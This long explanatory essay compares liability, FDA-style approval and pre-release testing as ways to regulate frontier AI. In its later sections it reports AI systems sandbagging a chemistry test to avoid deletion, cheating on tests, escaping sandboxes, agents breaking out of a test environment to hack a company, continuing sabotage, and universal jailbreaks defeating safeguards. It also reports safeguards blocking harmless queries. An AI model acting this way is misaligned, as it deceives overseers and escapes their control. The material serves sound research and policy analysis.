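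Anthropic's proposal partly addressed this by making developers share liability even when someone else misused the model. But a victim would still have to prove that a defect in the safety framework materially contributed to the disaster, which means showing what a better framework would have caught. If victims had an even chance of winning, the effective precaution in the example would save the developer $0.4 billion a year instead of $0.8 billion.

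Liability also deters less because litigation over a major disaster can last for years. A company has little reason to worry about a judgment that might arrive in ten years if it expects AI to transform the economy within three and believes the first company to get there will win most of the profits. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil notes that a company can also increase the danger without ever becoming liable, for instance by publishing research that helps its rivals catch up, which adds competitive pressure on the leading companies to be less careful.

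### Punitive damages, insurance and joint use

Weil would solve the judgment-proof problem by making developers pay for near misses. If a system causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen. He imagines an AI system that deceives people into joining a risky drug trial and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages.

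The scheme's main attraction is that the developer would pay while it still had the money. But the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation, and Weil acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to approve high multiples. Punitive damages also usually require proof of malice or recklessness, so he wants courts or legislatures to change the rules. In addition, the jury would have to estimate the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. Weil replies that regulators need a similar estimate, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how the system failed. That is true, but a single failure is weaker evidence of how often things will go wrong than of what can go wrong.

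The scheme also depends on what Weil calls warning shots, smaller accidents that come before the catastrophe. If a developer thinks these are unlikely, the punitive damages won't influence it. The cyberattacks by AI agents for which California is suing OpenAI look like warning shots, which is somewhat encouraging for the scheme. But a dangerous system might behave well until it could do enormous damage.

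Weil also proposes compulsory liability insurance, with the required coverage rising with a model's dangerous capabilities. Developers are unlikely to buy enough insurance voluntarily, because part of the premium covers losses that bankruptcy would otherwise let them avoid. For the developer in the example, that part would be four-fifths. Weil was still presenting compulsory insurance alongside strict liability and punitive damages in early 2026, according to a Harvard College (2026) event listing.

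If the law required full coverage, a fair premium would be $5 billion a year without the effective precaution and $1 billion with it. The developer would then spend $3 billion on the precaution to save $4 billion in premiums, which is the right result for society. But the insurer can base the premium on the precaution only if it can tell whether the developer has taken it. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) finds that insurance requirements tend to strengthen the incentive to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and weaken it when they can't. An insurer would therefore need much of the knowledge that Anthropic said a state agency lacked.

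It would also need an enormous amount of money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, but it treats catastrophic risks as a separate problem. Compulsory insurance is also partly a form of enforcement before harm occurs. Under Weil's plan, a developer could deploy its model only if it could buy a policy or raise the capital to insure itself. He admits that this makes the plan "a bit of a hybrid."

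Shavell generally preferred to use liability and regulation together. In his model, the regulator sets a minimum standard, lower than the one it would choose without liability, and the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to do more than the minimum. But if firms are too poor to pay for the harm they cause, or too unlikely to be sued, liability adds nothing, and the regulator should set the standard as if liability didn't exist. Both cases probably apply to frontier AI. Liability can work for a $2 billion cyberattack, which a large developer could pay for, but it works much less well for a disaster that would cost several times what the company is worth.

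Weil disagrees about how much regulators can contribute, arguing that they can enforce established safety practices but can't make companies discover new ones. He says nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe, and that strict liability would reward a company for finding out. Anthropic's negligence-based version helps with the judgment-proof problem, but by his reasoning it would encourage less of this research, because a developer judged against best practices has little reason to go beyond them.

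### How Anthropic's position changed

California's SB 53 adopted most of the exceptions in Anthropic's 2024 proposal, including penalties for false statements and for breaches of a company's own framework. Developers generally have 15 days to report an incident, the period Anthropic had requested the year before. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill and contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. But SB 53 left out the proposal's central liability rule, under which courts would consider a developer's safety framework when deciding who should pay for a catastrophe.

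Anthropic continued to defend liability in Illinois. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was backing SB 3444, a bill that would have shielded developers from some liability for catastrophes, while Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261. The rival bill required public safety plans and incident reports, and made developers liable for certain harms to children. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that both companies then endorsed the outside-audit law that Illinois passed. Anthropic was already open to outside audits in August 2024, when Amodei listed outside auditors among the possible forms of adaptable regulation and objected mainly to the state's control over what they checked.

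The larger change came in June 2026, when Anthropic wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient" and that the government should be able to block or deter dangerous deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described these ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets out the details, mainly for the federal government, but invites states to adapt them. Developers would have to hire independent evaluators. The enforcement options include allowing an agency to fine a developer for releasing a model with inadequately controlled risks, forbid further releases until the developer corrects its violations, and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

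Some of the 2024 distrust of regulators remains in the framework. One suggested safeguard would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. The agency could act only on specific failures, such as a missing evaluation, or on a finding by the developer or an evaluator that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic also kept its commitment to liability. Under the framework, complying with a federal law would not protect a developer from claims under state law.

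According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), Amodei wrote that nobody had known in 2024 what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so early rules might have missed the most important ones. He did not say that he had been wrong. He had also predicted in 2024 that detailed rules might make sense in two to three years, and the new framework appeared a little under two years later. But he had wanted to wait for practices to mature, and in 2026 Anthropic still described frontier AI evaluation as a young discipline without a mature group of independent evaluators. The danger had changed more than the practices had, and Anthropic pointed to the software vulnerabilities that its Mythos model had found.

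By October 2026 Anthropic had turned these ideas into a draft federal bill, which leaked to the press. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block a dangerous model and support the request with an independent evaluator's assessment. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the government could make this request only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds for casualties and damage. This is close to the "imminent, catastrophic risks" for which Anthropic would have allowed pre-harm enforcement in July 2024. Cimino wrote that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power when it needs to.

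## Drug approval as a model for AI

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would have to persuade a court that a model was dangerous before it could block a release. American drug law puts the burden of proof on the company, which may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed evidence that the drug is safe and effective. People who call for pre-market approval of AI models usually have this system in mind.

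### How a drug reaches the market

A drug company begins with laboratory and animal studies, which help show whether a compound is toxic and what dose a person might tolerate. To test the compound on people, the company must file an Investigational New Drug application. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, the application includes the animal results, manufacturing information, a plan for each human study and any earlier data from people. The federal drug statute, in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, allows the trial to begin without formal approval 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects.

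The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold, an order that delays or stops a trial. The grounds include an unreasonable risk to participants, unqualified investigators, misleading information for volunteers, and too little information about the trial's risks. The FDA can impose a hold at any time, but it must give its reasons in writing and respond within 30 days to a request to lift the hold. Holds are rare. The FDA more often suggests improvements, and it gives companies wide latitude in designing their trials.

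The trials usually have three phases.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Learn more about side effects and whether the drug seems to work | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug works and find less common side effects | About 25–30% |

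Multiplying the figures in the last column gives a success rate of about 6 or 7 percent for drugs that enter human trials. Companies abandon most of the others after disappointing results, so the FDA never has to refuse them.

A company that gets through phase 3 applies for permission to sell the drug and must provide "substantial evidence" that it works. The Fourth Circuit's *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972) quotes the statutory definition, which calls for "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. Experts must be able to conclude fairly from those investigations that the drug will do what its label claims. A controlled trial compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't, because many people recover without treatment. The FDA normally expects two large controlled trials. After the company applies, the agency has 180 days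 to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing, unless the two sides agree on more time. If the FDA misses the deadline at this stage, the company still can't sell the drug.

Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26 percent chance of including at least one case. The FDA therefore continues to monitor drugs after approval, and some companies run further studies on several thousand patients. The amended act in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938) lets the FDA withdraw a drug's approval if new evidence shows that the drug is not safe under its approved conditions of use or that substantial evidence of its effectiveness is lacking.

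### How the FDA got these powers

The first national drug law, passed in 1906, banned adulterated and mislabeled drugs but did not require companies to test them. The FDA asked for a new law in 1933. The bill then stalled in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's *Part II*, a history of the 1938 act.

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective drug against streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and shipped it around the country as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed 107 people, many of them children, according to the FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law History*.

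*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) explains that the government could do little about Massengill's elixir because selling an untested poison as medicine was legal. The FDA sent almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles, but it had legal grounds to seize them only because the word "elixir" on the label implied that the product contained alcohol, and it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution," the FDA would have had no authority to seize it. Inspectors and local officials recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons. The company's owner regretted the deaths but denied any responsibility for them.

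Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year. The law required companies to give the FDA evidence of a drug's safety before selling it, but they didn't have to prove that the drug worked. The FDA also had only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of AI.

The next disaster involved thalidomide, a sedative that many women took during pregnancy. It caused severe birth defects in Germany, Britain and other countries. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve it in the United States, but seventeen affected children were still born there because the company that hoped to sell it had distributed it to doctors as an experimental drug. In 1962 Congress passed amendments that had been pending before the scandal. They extended the deadline to 180 days, tightened control of human trials, and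 directed the FDA to refuse or withdraw approval for drugs that lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness, according to a Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw.

Thalidomide worked as a sedative, and the FDA kept it off the market with safety powers it had held since 1938. The case is therefore better evidence for those powers, and for supervising products while companies are still testing them, than for the 1962 law's best-known requirement, that drugs be proven effective. It also took a disaster to get each law through Congress, and supporters of AI approval would like to act before one happens.

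### The argument for an FDA for AI

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the foundations of modern AI, has repeatedly compared AI regulation to drug approval. In the autumn of 2026 he told The Guardian that AI companies should have to give an independent authority strong statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm. He said the thalidomide disaster had shown that "releasing and then suing them isn't the right way to do it," according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*.

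Hinton's argument challenges the liability approach. Hardly anyone thinks drug companies should be free to skip clinical trials and settle with the families of patients who die, even though the companies know more about their products than the FDA does and expect to pay when those products injure people. Massengill had a reputation to lose and customers who could sue, yet it didn't run an animal test that, in Ballentine's view, would have easily revealed the danger. One careless company doesn't prove that liability fails in general, but a compulsory test prevents that kind of carelessness.

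The comparison also suggests an answer to Anthropic's 2024 complaint that nobody yet knew the best safety practices. In AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak cite the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, regulation has to come before a mature science of AI testing, because companies will pay for that science only when they can't sell their products without it.

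History only partly supports this. The toxicity tests that Massengill skipped existed in 1937, and published studies had already linked diethylene glycol to kidney damage. British researchers published their randomized trial of streptomycin, a tuberculosis drug, in 1948, 14 years before Congress required controlled trials. Approval rules made good methods routine and led to an enormous amount of evidence, but lawmakers had workable methods to start from. They would have far fewer if they required proof that an AI model would never escape human control.

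AI Now also argues that a rich technology company can treat fines as a yearly business expense, but can't treat a refusal of permission to sell that way. This is a fair criticism of the state laws, because their penalties are so small. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, calls for licensing, independent tests before release, and legal authority to halt dangerous work, because nobody could pay for the largest disasters afterward.

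AI company leaders have proposed milder versions. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, but chose the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, as his main model, according to *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026). In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that the companies would pay for and the government would oversee. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers could sell a model in the United States only if it passed. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan or its general direction, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI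 from breaking the world*.

Aircraft certification relies less than drug approval on testing the product on a sample of people. The FAA and the manufacturer agree on requirements for a new design and on a test or analysis to show that it meets each one. *Certified Safe* prefers this model too, noting that American commercial aviation had only two fatalities between 2010 and 2024. That record leaves out two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had relied heavily on Boeing's engineers to certify the plane and had not understood how a new flight-control system could behave. An AI regulator that depended on developers for its expertise could make the same mistake.

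### How well frontier AI fits the model

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They concluded that approval regulation would fit frontier AI poorly if lawmakers applied it simplistically. In their view, the regulated product was hard to define, and too many parties shared the work of building and deploying a model. The harms were also too uncertain for ordinary probability estimates and could spread beyond a model's users. They thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could help overcome some of these problems.

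The FDA approves a drug for the uses on its label, so a trial can measure one result, such as whether patients with a certain cancer live longer. A frontier model has no such list of uses. Doctors may also prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, which narrows the difference, but a drug still has far fewer uses than a chatbot. Hinton's test is whether a model does more good than harm. To apply it, a regulator would have to add up the effects of software that writes school essays, finds security flaws and gives medical advice, and there is no known method for doing so.

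A narrower test is more practical. A regulator could check only whether a model creates one of the catastrophic risks in the state laws, such as by giving a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon. Hassabis's plan takes roughly this approach. This would resemble the 1938 drug law, which was about safety, more than the 1962 law, which also made companies prove a benefit. Customers would still judge whether a model was useful.

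A drug also stays the same after approval. Its application has to describe its ingredients and how the company will make it, and the statute doesn't allow a company to amend an application to cover a different drug. An AI model is in one way even more stable, because anyone with access to its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can copy them exactly. But developers often retrain their models, and customers connect them to new tools and data, so regulators who approved the original model might know little about the system people are using a year later.

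The FDA is already struggling with this in its own field. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Such devices accept open-ended inputs, give variable answers and can change as companies alter their models or prompts, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The developer of the underlying model, rather than the device maker, may make these changes (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA suggested letting model developers confidentially file information about their models for the agency to consult, though a filing would not authorize any medical use.

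The agency also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterward, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That trade could make sense for software that helps a doctor read X-rays, because a hospital can notice the software's errors and stop using it, but it makes less sense for a model that might help someone start an epidemic. The FDA, which has perhaps more experience with product approval than any other agency, doubts that its usual methods will work unchanged on generative AI.

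Drug trials work because researchers can test a drug on a few thousand patients who resemble the people who will later take it. No comparable sample exists for an AI model. Its users will include people who search for the one request that gets past its safeguards, so an average over ordinary requests may reveal little about the worst case. These statistical limits are severe enough to restrict what any approval could guarantee. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, contrasts AI with medicine for this reason, saying that medicine can rely on randomized trials while AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation.

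Most drugs endanger only the people who take them, so they can be tested in stages, starting with a trial so small that few people can get hurt. Antibiotics are one exception, because their overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect others. A small trial of an AI model would not limit harm to its participants. If one of 50 early testers used the model to build a weapon, the victims would be strangers who had never agreed to take part. Hinton has also warned in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'* that if an AI system takes over, "you don't get a second chance." These risks to outsiders strengthen the case for acting before harm occurs, but they weaken the case for copying the FDA's method, which is partly to learn how dangerous a drug is by letting a small number of people take the risk.

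An unreleased model can be dangerous too. In one of the 2026 escapes, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a machine learning company. A regulator that examined only finished products would not have helped prevent this. A thief could also steal an unreleased model's weights and would then have the model without paying the hundreds of millions of dollars it may have cost to train.

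Drug law offers a useful precedent because the FDA's supervision starts well before a drug goes on sale. *Certified Safe* proposes an even earlier first check for AI, requiring developers to get authorization before training a large model. To get it, a developer would have to estimate how the model's abilities would develop and show that its own security was adequate. During training, the regulator would set the conditions for release and the developer would plan an experiment for each. The developer would then run the experiments, and if the results satisfied the regulator, it would issue a permit listing the allowed uses and the safeguards to maintain.

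A developer could use a model inside the company without permission, an obvious gap in the plan that the proposal lists first among its five main challenges. A drug company has to sell a drug to profit from it, and thousands of doctors and pharmacists will notice, but an AI developer can profit from a model without releasing it, for instance by having it write software or design the next model. To catch unauthorized internal use, a regulator would have to monitor the company's computers or rely on whistleblowers.

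The last difference is expertise. An FDA review team includes a physician, a statistician, a pharmacologist and a chemist, and the agency has been reviewing new drugs since 1938. Most of the people who could do similar work on AI work for AI companies. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector and that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power. Hatheway sees this as a reason to build independent capacity and cites drug trials as the precedent, but it is also a reason to expect regulators to make mistakes early on.

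In June 2026, the federal government withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears and asked OpenAI to limit a new model to a few companies. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House adviser on AI, called this in effect an approval system with no published standard. Companies didn't know what they had to prove, and he thought the officials didn't know either. The administration had fired the new head of its AI testing center within days of hiring him. He argued that without a standard, officials would refuse every request to release a powerful model. He considered the safety concerns legitimate, so his criticism applies more to badly prepared approval than to approval itself. The FDA can refuse a drug without seeming arbitrary largely because the company knows in advance what evidence it needs.

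### What approval costs

Developing a drug and getting it through the FDA can take many years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly for clinical trials, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Drug Approval Process*. Hinton estimates that convincing the FDA costs about $1 billion, and says that a similar process "seems like the very least we should have for AI," according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. That cost is twice the yearly revenue threshold for a large frontier developer under the state laws. The richest developers could afford it, but a new competitor might not be able to.

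Time is a bigger problem than money. The three phases of drug trials take roughly two to seven years, and AI developers often replace their best models within months. A model that spent that long in trials would be obsolete before it went on sale. Developers could tolerate Hassabis's 30 days, but a month is too short to observe the kind of slow or rare harms that drug trials look for.

The classic study of these costs is the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), which counted new chemical entities, drugs whose active ingredient had never been on the market before. About 40 a year reached the American market in the decade before the 1962 amendments, and about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between drug sales and new drugs to estimate how many there would have been without the law, and attributed essentially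 the whole decline to it. He also found little sign that the law had reduced the share of new drugs that didn't work, since doctors had already been quick to abandon those. He estimated that, on balance, the amendments cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their prescriptions.

Later work supports part of this. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Because the number also fell in Britain, something other than the American law, such as a shortage of promising ideas, must have caused much of the decline. But the larger fall in the United States suggests that regulation roughly doubled the cost of each new drug there.

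Peltzman's estimate of the benefits looks too low. After 1962 the FDA had to review the drugs it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962, when companies had to prove only safety. It found about 30 percent of more than 3,400 products ineffective, and doctors were evidently still using some of them. A count of new drugs also gives a breakthrough and a minor variation equal weight, so a fall of more than half in the count doesn't mean that patients lost more than half of the benefit from new drugs.

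Critics of the FDA argue that it is too cautious because its officials face more blame for approving a dangerous drug than for delaying a good one. The victims of a dangerous drug can be identified, so reporters interview their families and Congress holds hearings. When a good drug is delayed, patients die of the disease it would have treated, and few of their relatives ever learn that a treatment was awaiting approval. President Kennedy gave the FDA's Frances Kelsey a medal for holding back thalidomide, but an official can't expect similar recognition for approving a good drug six months early.

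The bias can change, however. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers, which shortened reviews considerably. A good part of the delay had come from a shortage of staff rather than from careful science. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn as unsafe cost no more than about 56,000 years.

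Critics fault the FDA both for keeping medical AI off the market and for letting it on too easily. An opinion piece, RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), cites a review in which 97 percent of AI devices for eye care were available in the European Union and only 8 percent in the United States. One chest X-ray system can identify 124 kinds of finding abroad but is authorized for five in the United States. The gap in access is large, but these figures don't measure how many patients the missing devices would have helped, and some companies may never have applied for authorization. A law journal article, *FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026), argues that the FDA is letting AI devices onto the market with too little validation, mostly by finding them "substantially equivalent" to older products. Both complaints could be right, since a process designed for other products can delay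 good AI devices and still let bad ones through.

Wrongly approving a frontier AI system could do far more harm than wrongly approving any drug. If a one-month review costs society $2 billion in delayed benefits but lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.5 percentage points, the review is worth $5 billion and the delay is justified. If it lowers the chance by only 0.1 points, the review is worth $1 billion and the delay is not justified. These figures are invented, and nobody can yet supply reliable ones. The International AI Safety Report, which a California State Assembly committee analysis quotes, warns of mistakes in both directions.

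Delay can also reduce safety. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps defenders repair them, but they can't use it while it is under review. Foreign competition also complicates review. Americans generally can't buy a drug that the FDA hasn't approved, but they can download an open model from another country, and so can criminals. TechCentral notes that Hassabis wants his tests to apply to every frontier model but doesn't explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers to submit theirs.

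### What a state could borrow

Drug approval is mainly a federal system. The statute covers any new drug in interstate commerce, so one FDA decision determines whether a drug can be sold nationwide. The 1937 elixir came from a single company in Tennessee and killed people in 15 states. Tennessee could have inspected the company, but the other states could only search their own drugstores. Ballentine recounts that Walter Campbell, the FDA's commissioner at the time, said a comprehensive national law was the only remedy.

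California's position resembles Tennessee's, because many of the leading AI developers are based there. Its officials could visit the offices where people train and test models, which matters if the danger begins before release. A state without developers would have little to inspect and could at most try to keep a model away from its own residents. That would not protect them, because someone in another state could use the model to attack them.

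California has had its own drug approval process for decades. Section 111550 of its Health and Safety Code allows companies to sell a new drug in the state if either the FDA or the state's health department has approved it. Drug companies overwhelmingly choose federal approval, because state approval doesn't let them sell nationwide. AI has no federal approval process, so a state system would matter more. But if several states set up their own, a developer might have to pass different tests in each. Bommasani and colleagues want states to try new policies while working toward common rules that would reduce this burden on developers.

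A state AI regulator would be easier to staff than the FDA in one respect, because it would oversee fewer than ten developers, while the FDA handles a huge range of products. The state would need perhaps a few dozen specialists and could pay them with fees like those that sped up drug reviews, though the companies could still offer them more money.

A state with a small staff could start with the rules for human drug trials instead of those for final approval. A developer would notify the state before training a large model, using it internally or releasing it, and could go ahead after 30 days unless officials objected. Officials could impose a hold at any time, but they would have to give written reasons and answer any appeal promptly. The California ballot proposal for an AI Safety Commission also included state review before release, but tied it to increases in a model's capability. A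 notice system would catch less than a full approval system, because overworked officials might let a dangerous model through by doing nothing. But a staff shortage wouldn't automatically keep every new model off the market, and the state would learn about dangerous work while there was still time to stop it.

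## What testing before release can show about an AI model

Officials with 30 days to object to a new AI model would need evidence, and most of it would have to come from tests. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a company's network. Disposition tests measure whether it does dangerous things without being asked. Safeguard tests measure how easily someone can get past the protections around a dangerous ability. A regulator needs all three kinds of test, because a model that would never attack a hospital unprompted might still do so if a customer asked.

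### Capability tests

Hacking is the easiest dangerous ability to test because a computer can check whether a break-in worked. In a capture-the-flag challenge, testers hide a piece of text in a vulnerable system, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the text. A cyber range is a simulated network that the model has to take over step by step. One range at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Human experts would need about 20 hours for it, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

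Nobody can safely test a biological weapon, so developers measure how much a model helps people with difficult scientific work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Participants worked on a task about either rare earth elements or viruses that infect bacteria, and 27 of the 32 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original an idea was.

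A model fails a capability test by scoring too high, and developers set the thresholds in their own safety frameworks. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have crossed it. A state would have trouble enforcing such a threshold in court because it could not point to a result that was plainly too high.

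A capability test can understate what a model can do if the testers give it poor tools or too little time, or if the model holds back. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test with a hidden note that threatened high-scoring models with deletion. The model worked out the correct answers but then gave enough wrong ones to fail. A test can also overstate what a model can do if the model exploits a flaw in the test instead of solving the task. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating had attempted it. Testers therefore have to examine what the model did as well as its score.

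### Disposition tests

Researchers test a model's disposition by giving it an opportunity to misbehave without telling it to. In Anthropic's Siren test, described in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), an AI agent gets a routine job inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems. The researchers weakened 26 sandboxes and left something useful outside, such as a password. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, some jobs can't be finished without leaving the sandbox and some messages stress urgency, but none gives the agent permission to leave. An agent that gets out enters a second sandbox, where it can't do real damage.

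Anthropic's four most recent models looked outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32 percent of more than 1,700 scenarios. In 0.6 to 1.6 percent of scenarios, they used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the job allowed. The older Mythos 5 did so in 25.8 percent. When the researchers added a description of the sandbox and its rules to the instructions, the recent models left it about 2 percent of the time or less, so unclear instructions probably caused some of the misbehavior. Mythos 5 still left the sandbox in almost a quarter of scenarios.

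Deciding what should count as failing is harder. Every Siren scenario contains a temptation and most ordinary jobs don't, so a 1 percent failure rate in the test doesn't mean that 1 percent of real jobs would go wrong. But a model that does millions of jobs will encounter many temptations. A different test, from AISI, checks whether a model will continue sabotage already under way. Among Anthropic's models, Mythos Preview did so 7 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 3 percent of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did. AISI urged caution about these results because models increasingly recognize tests and the tests cover few kinds of misbehavior. A regulator would have to choose an acceptable failure rate without knowing how many real accidents it would correspond to.

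### Safeguard tests

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add separate software that blocks them. Red-teamers, testers who act as attackers, then look for ways around these protections. The most serious failure is a universal jailbreak, a general method that defeats a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* notes that the time the institute's red-teamers took to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

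No model would pass a test that required its safeguards to stop every attacker. A more realistic standard would specify how long the safeguards must withstand a skilled team to count as adequate. Safeguards that take experts several hours to break would discourage a casual user but not a well-funded group, and once an attacker publishes a working jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the work.

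Safeguards also block legitimate work. Mowshowitz estimates in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a public model that Anthropic released in June 2026, intervened on about 5 percent of ordinary queries. They sent a broad range of biology questions, some of them obviously harmless, to a weaker model. He thought Anthropic should try to reduce the rate but understood why it preferred false alarms to missed threats. Safeguard tests should measure both false alarms and missed threats.

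### The decision to restrict Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best example of tests affecting a release. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that the model's hacking skills far exceeded those of earlier models and that it would not release the model to the public. Instead, it gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. The first group included Microsoft, Google, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the program.

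Outside tests supported much of Anthropic's account. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement on simulated attacks. The first version that AISI tested completed a simulated 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version, which Anthropic gave to its partners, completed it in 6 of 10. The later version also took over a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. AISI has since begun building harder tests with active defenses.

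In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence, treating finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. For exploitation, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months). Skeptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well and had been released without causing a catastrophe. Epoch found that some of these skeptics were relying on results from the earlier version of Mythos Preview, and that both models were close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks.

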